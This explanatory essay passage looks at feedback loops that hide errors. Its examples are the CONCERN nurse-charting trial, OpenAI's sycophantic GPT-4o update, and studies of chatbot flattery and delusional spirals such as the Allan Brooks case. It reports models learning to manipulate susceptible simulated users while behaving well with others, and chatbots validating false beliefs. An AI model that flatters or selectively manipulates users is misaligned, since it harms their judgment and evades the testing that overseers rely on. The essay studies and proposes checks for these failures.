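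The analysis counted only each patient's first adverse event, so it left out deaths that followed a transfer. The extra transfers could therefore have removed some deaths from the count. Before adjustment, though, the extra transfers amounted to less than 0.2% of patients and the gap in deaths was 0.4%, so the transfers could explain less than half of the gap. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and results might differ at hospitals where nurses chart differently. Still, few prediction systems have such good evidence that they help patients.

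The benefit depends on nurses continuing to chart as they did when the model learned from them. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system "would not work without" nurses' expertise and decisions. The score could change those decisions. A nurse who sees a green icon might check on a patient less often, and the sparser record would help keep the icon green. A red icon could also prompt extra checks, which would count as new signs of concern and help keep it red. Hospitals might also automate the charting, and an entry would then no longer show that a nurse had chosen to check on the patient. The trial does not report any such change in charting, but one year is a short time for habits to change.

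Using other evidence alongside the charting would make the system less vulnerable, because a falling blood pressure is still informative even if nurses change how often they record it. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared models on the records of intensive care patients from 208 US hospitals. A model based only on how often staff recorded observations identified 23% of the patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest, and 19% of its warnings were right. Adding the content of the observations, such as heart rate and blood pressure, raised these figures to 28% and 26%.

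### The GPT-4o update

Developers of language models also train on data that their models help to produce, including users' ratings of earlier answers. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

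The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores an answer as

(1 − w) · quality + w · approval

An honest answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.7 and an approval of 0.8. The honest answer scores higher as long as w, the weight on approval, is below one-third. Each of two changes looks harmless on its own because it raises w only from 0 to 0.2, but together they raise it to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

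Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions and let a small share of users try it. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

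The trial with users was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people rate flattery higher, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement when ratings are compared.

OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it thanked the people who had spoken up.

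This product failure was recoverable because the change was sudden enough for people to notice and OpenAI had kept the earlier model. But rolling back could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice, and a slower drift toward flattery might have drawn fewer complaints.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already described a more extreme version in simulation. Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers, and the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Further safety training and automatic filtering helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

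Such a model would be easy to miss in testing. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test on 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. The models were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

### What flattery does to judgment

An experiment helps explain why OpenAI's users seemed satisfied. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one less inclined to take their side. The table shows the effect of flattery in points on the study's rating scales, adjusted for participants' personal characteristics.

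| What participants rated | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|
| How much they had been in the right | +1.06 |
| How likely they were to try to repair the relationship | −0.51 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.38 |
| How likely they were to use it again | +0.51 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.30 |
| Trust in its moral guidance | +0.31 |

A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings or repeat use would choose the flattering one. The users who could have reported the problem had become more confident that there wasn't one. But some of them may have been in the right, and the study measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

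Flattery can also mislead people without any false statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. In the classic version of this puzzle, people see 2, 4, 6 and guess that the numbers go up by two, but the rule is only that they increase. An assistant that then offers 8, 10, 12 strengthens the guess without testing it. An ordinary language model hindered people about as much as one told to flatter them. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often. Those who saw only examples that fit their guess became more confident without getting closer to the rule.

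### Long conversations and false beliefs

Some people have come to hold serious false beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who shared his complete transcript with the New York Times. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025) reports that he talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. He became convinced he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

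Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which had not read the earlier conversation and told him the discovery was almost certainly not real. When the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue the conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. This resembles the experiments in which models did better once researchers removed the assistant's own earlier replies.

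In November 2025, Brooks was among the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Three allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, and the other four concern suicides. The suits accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that the model was dangerously flattering. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to support. In August, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

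No one can tell from a chatbot transcript whether the person would have become ill anyway. People who are already developing a delusion may seek out long conversations, so the length of a conversation alone is weak evidence that it caused the belief.

Estimates of how common such conversations are have the same limitation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. The figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

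*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. The study measured the potential for harm and could seldom establish what happened to the person afterward. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for harm.

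### Finding errors that hide their own evidence

A mistaken prediction can change the person or the data that would normally expose the mistake. Users who have been flattered are poor judges of flattery. If a hospital withholds treatment from patients because it predicts they will do badly, those patients will do badly, and the prediction will appear correct. A useful check has to rely on something the prediction has not influenced.

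One way to get such evidence is to withhold the prediction from a randomly chosen group of people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give some clinicians access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups' patients fare. The CONCERN trial made this comparison between hospital units.

The same method can measure the feedback. In the overbooking example, a clinic that has settled at 20 missed appointments sees only that its prediction is accurate. Suppose it randomly picks some weeks to schedule as though it expected 10, and 15 patients stay away in those weeks instead of 20. Reducing the prediction by 10 prevented 5 missed appointments, so k is 0.5, and the clinic can calculate that only 10 patients would stay away if it stopped overbooking.

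If CONCERN saves one life for every 250 patients, a comparison group of 3,000 patients a year who go without it would have about 12 more deaths a year. Keeping such a group permanently would be hard to justify. But once every unit uses the system, a hospital has nothing to compare it with if nurses' charting changes. The hospital could introduce each major update to units in random order, which would provide a comparison for a few months without withholding the existing version from anyone.

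The comparison must also measure the right outcome. OpenAI compared users who had the new GPT-4o with users who did not, but it measured ratings, preferences and usage. It could have learned more by giving both models prompts in which a user confidently states something false and counting how often each model agreed. That test is easy to run and does not depend on the user's judgment. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good.

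Another remedy is to ask people later, after they have had time to see how the advice turned out. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who sends an angry message at a chatbot's suggestion may like the advice at the time and regret it a week later. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, in that users who seemed to have acted on distorted advice tended to rate those conversations worse than average. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favorably.

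Delayed feedback therefore works better for regrettable actions than for false beliefs, since a person who still holds the belief has no reason to complain. It is also too slow to stop a bad update within days, which OpenAI's monitoring did. Someone in Brooks's position needs a check from another person, or at least from a chatbot that has not read the conversation.
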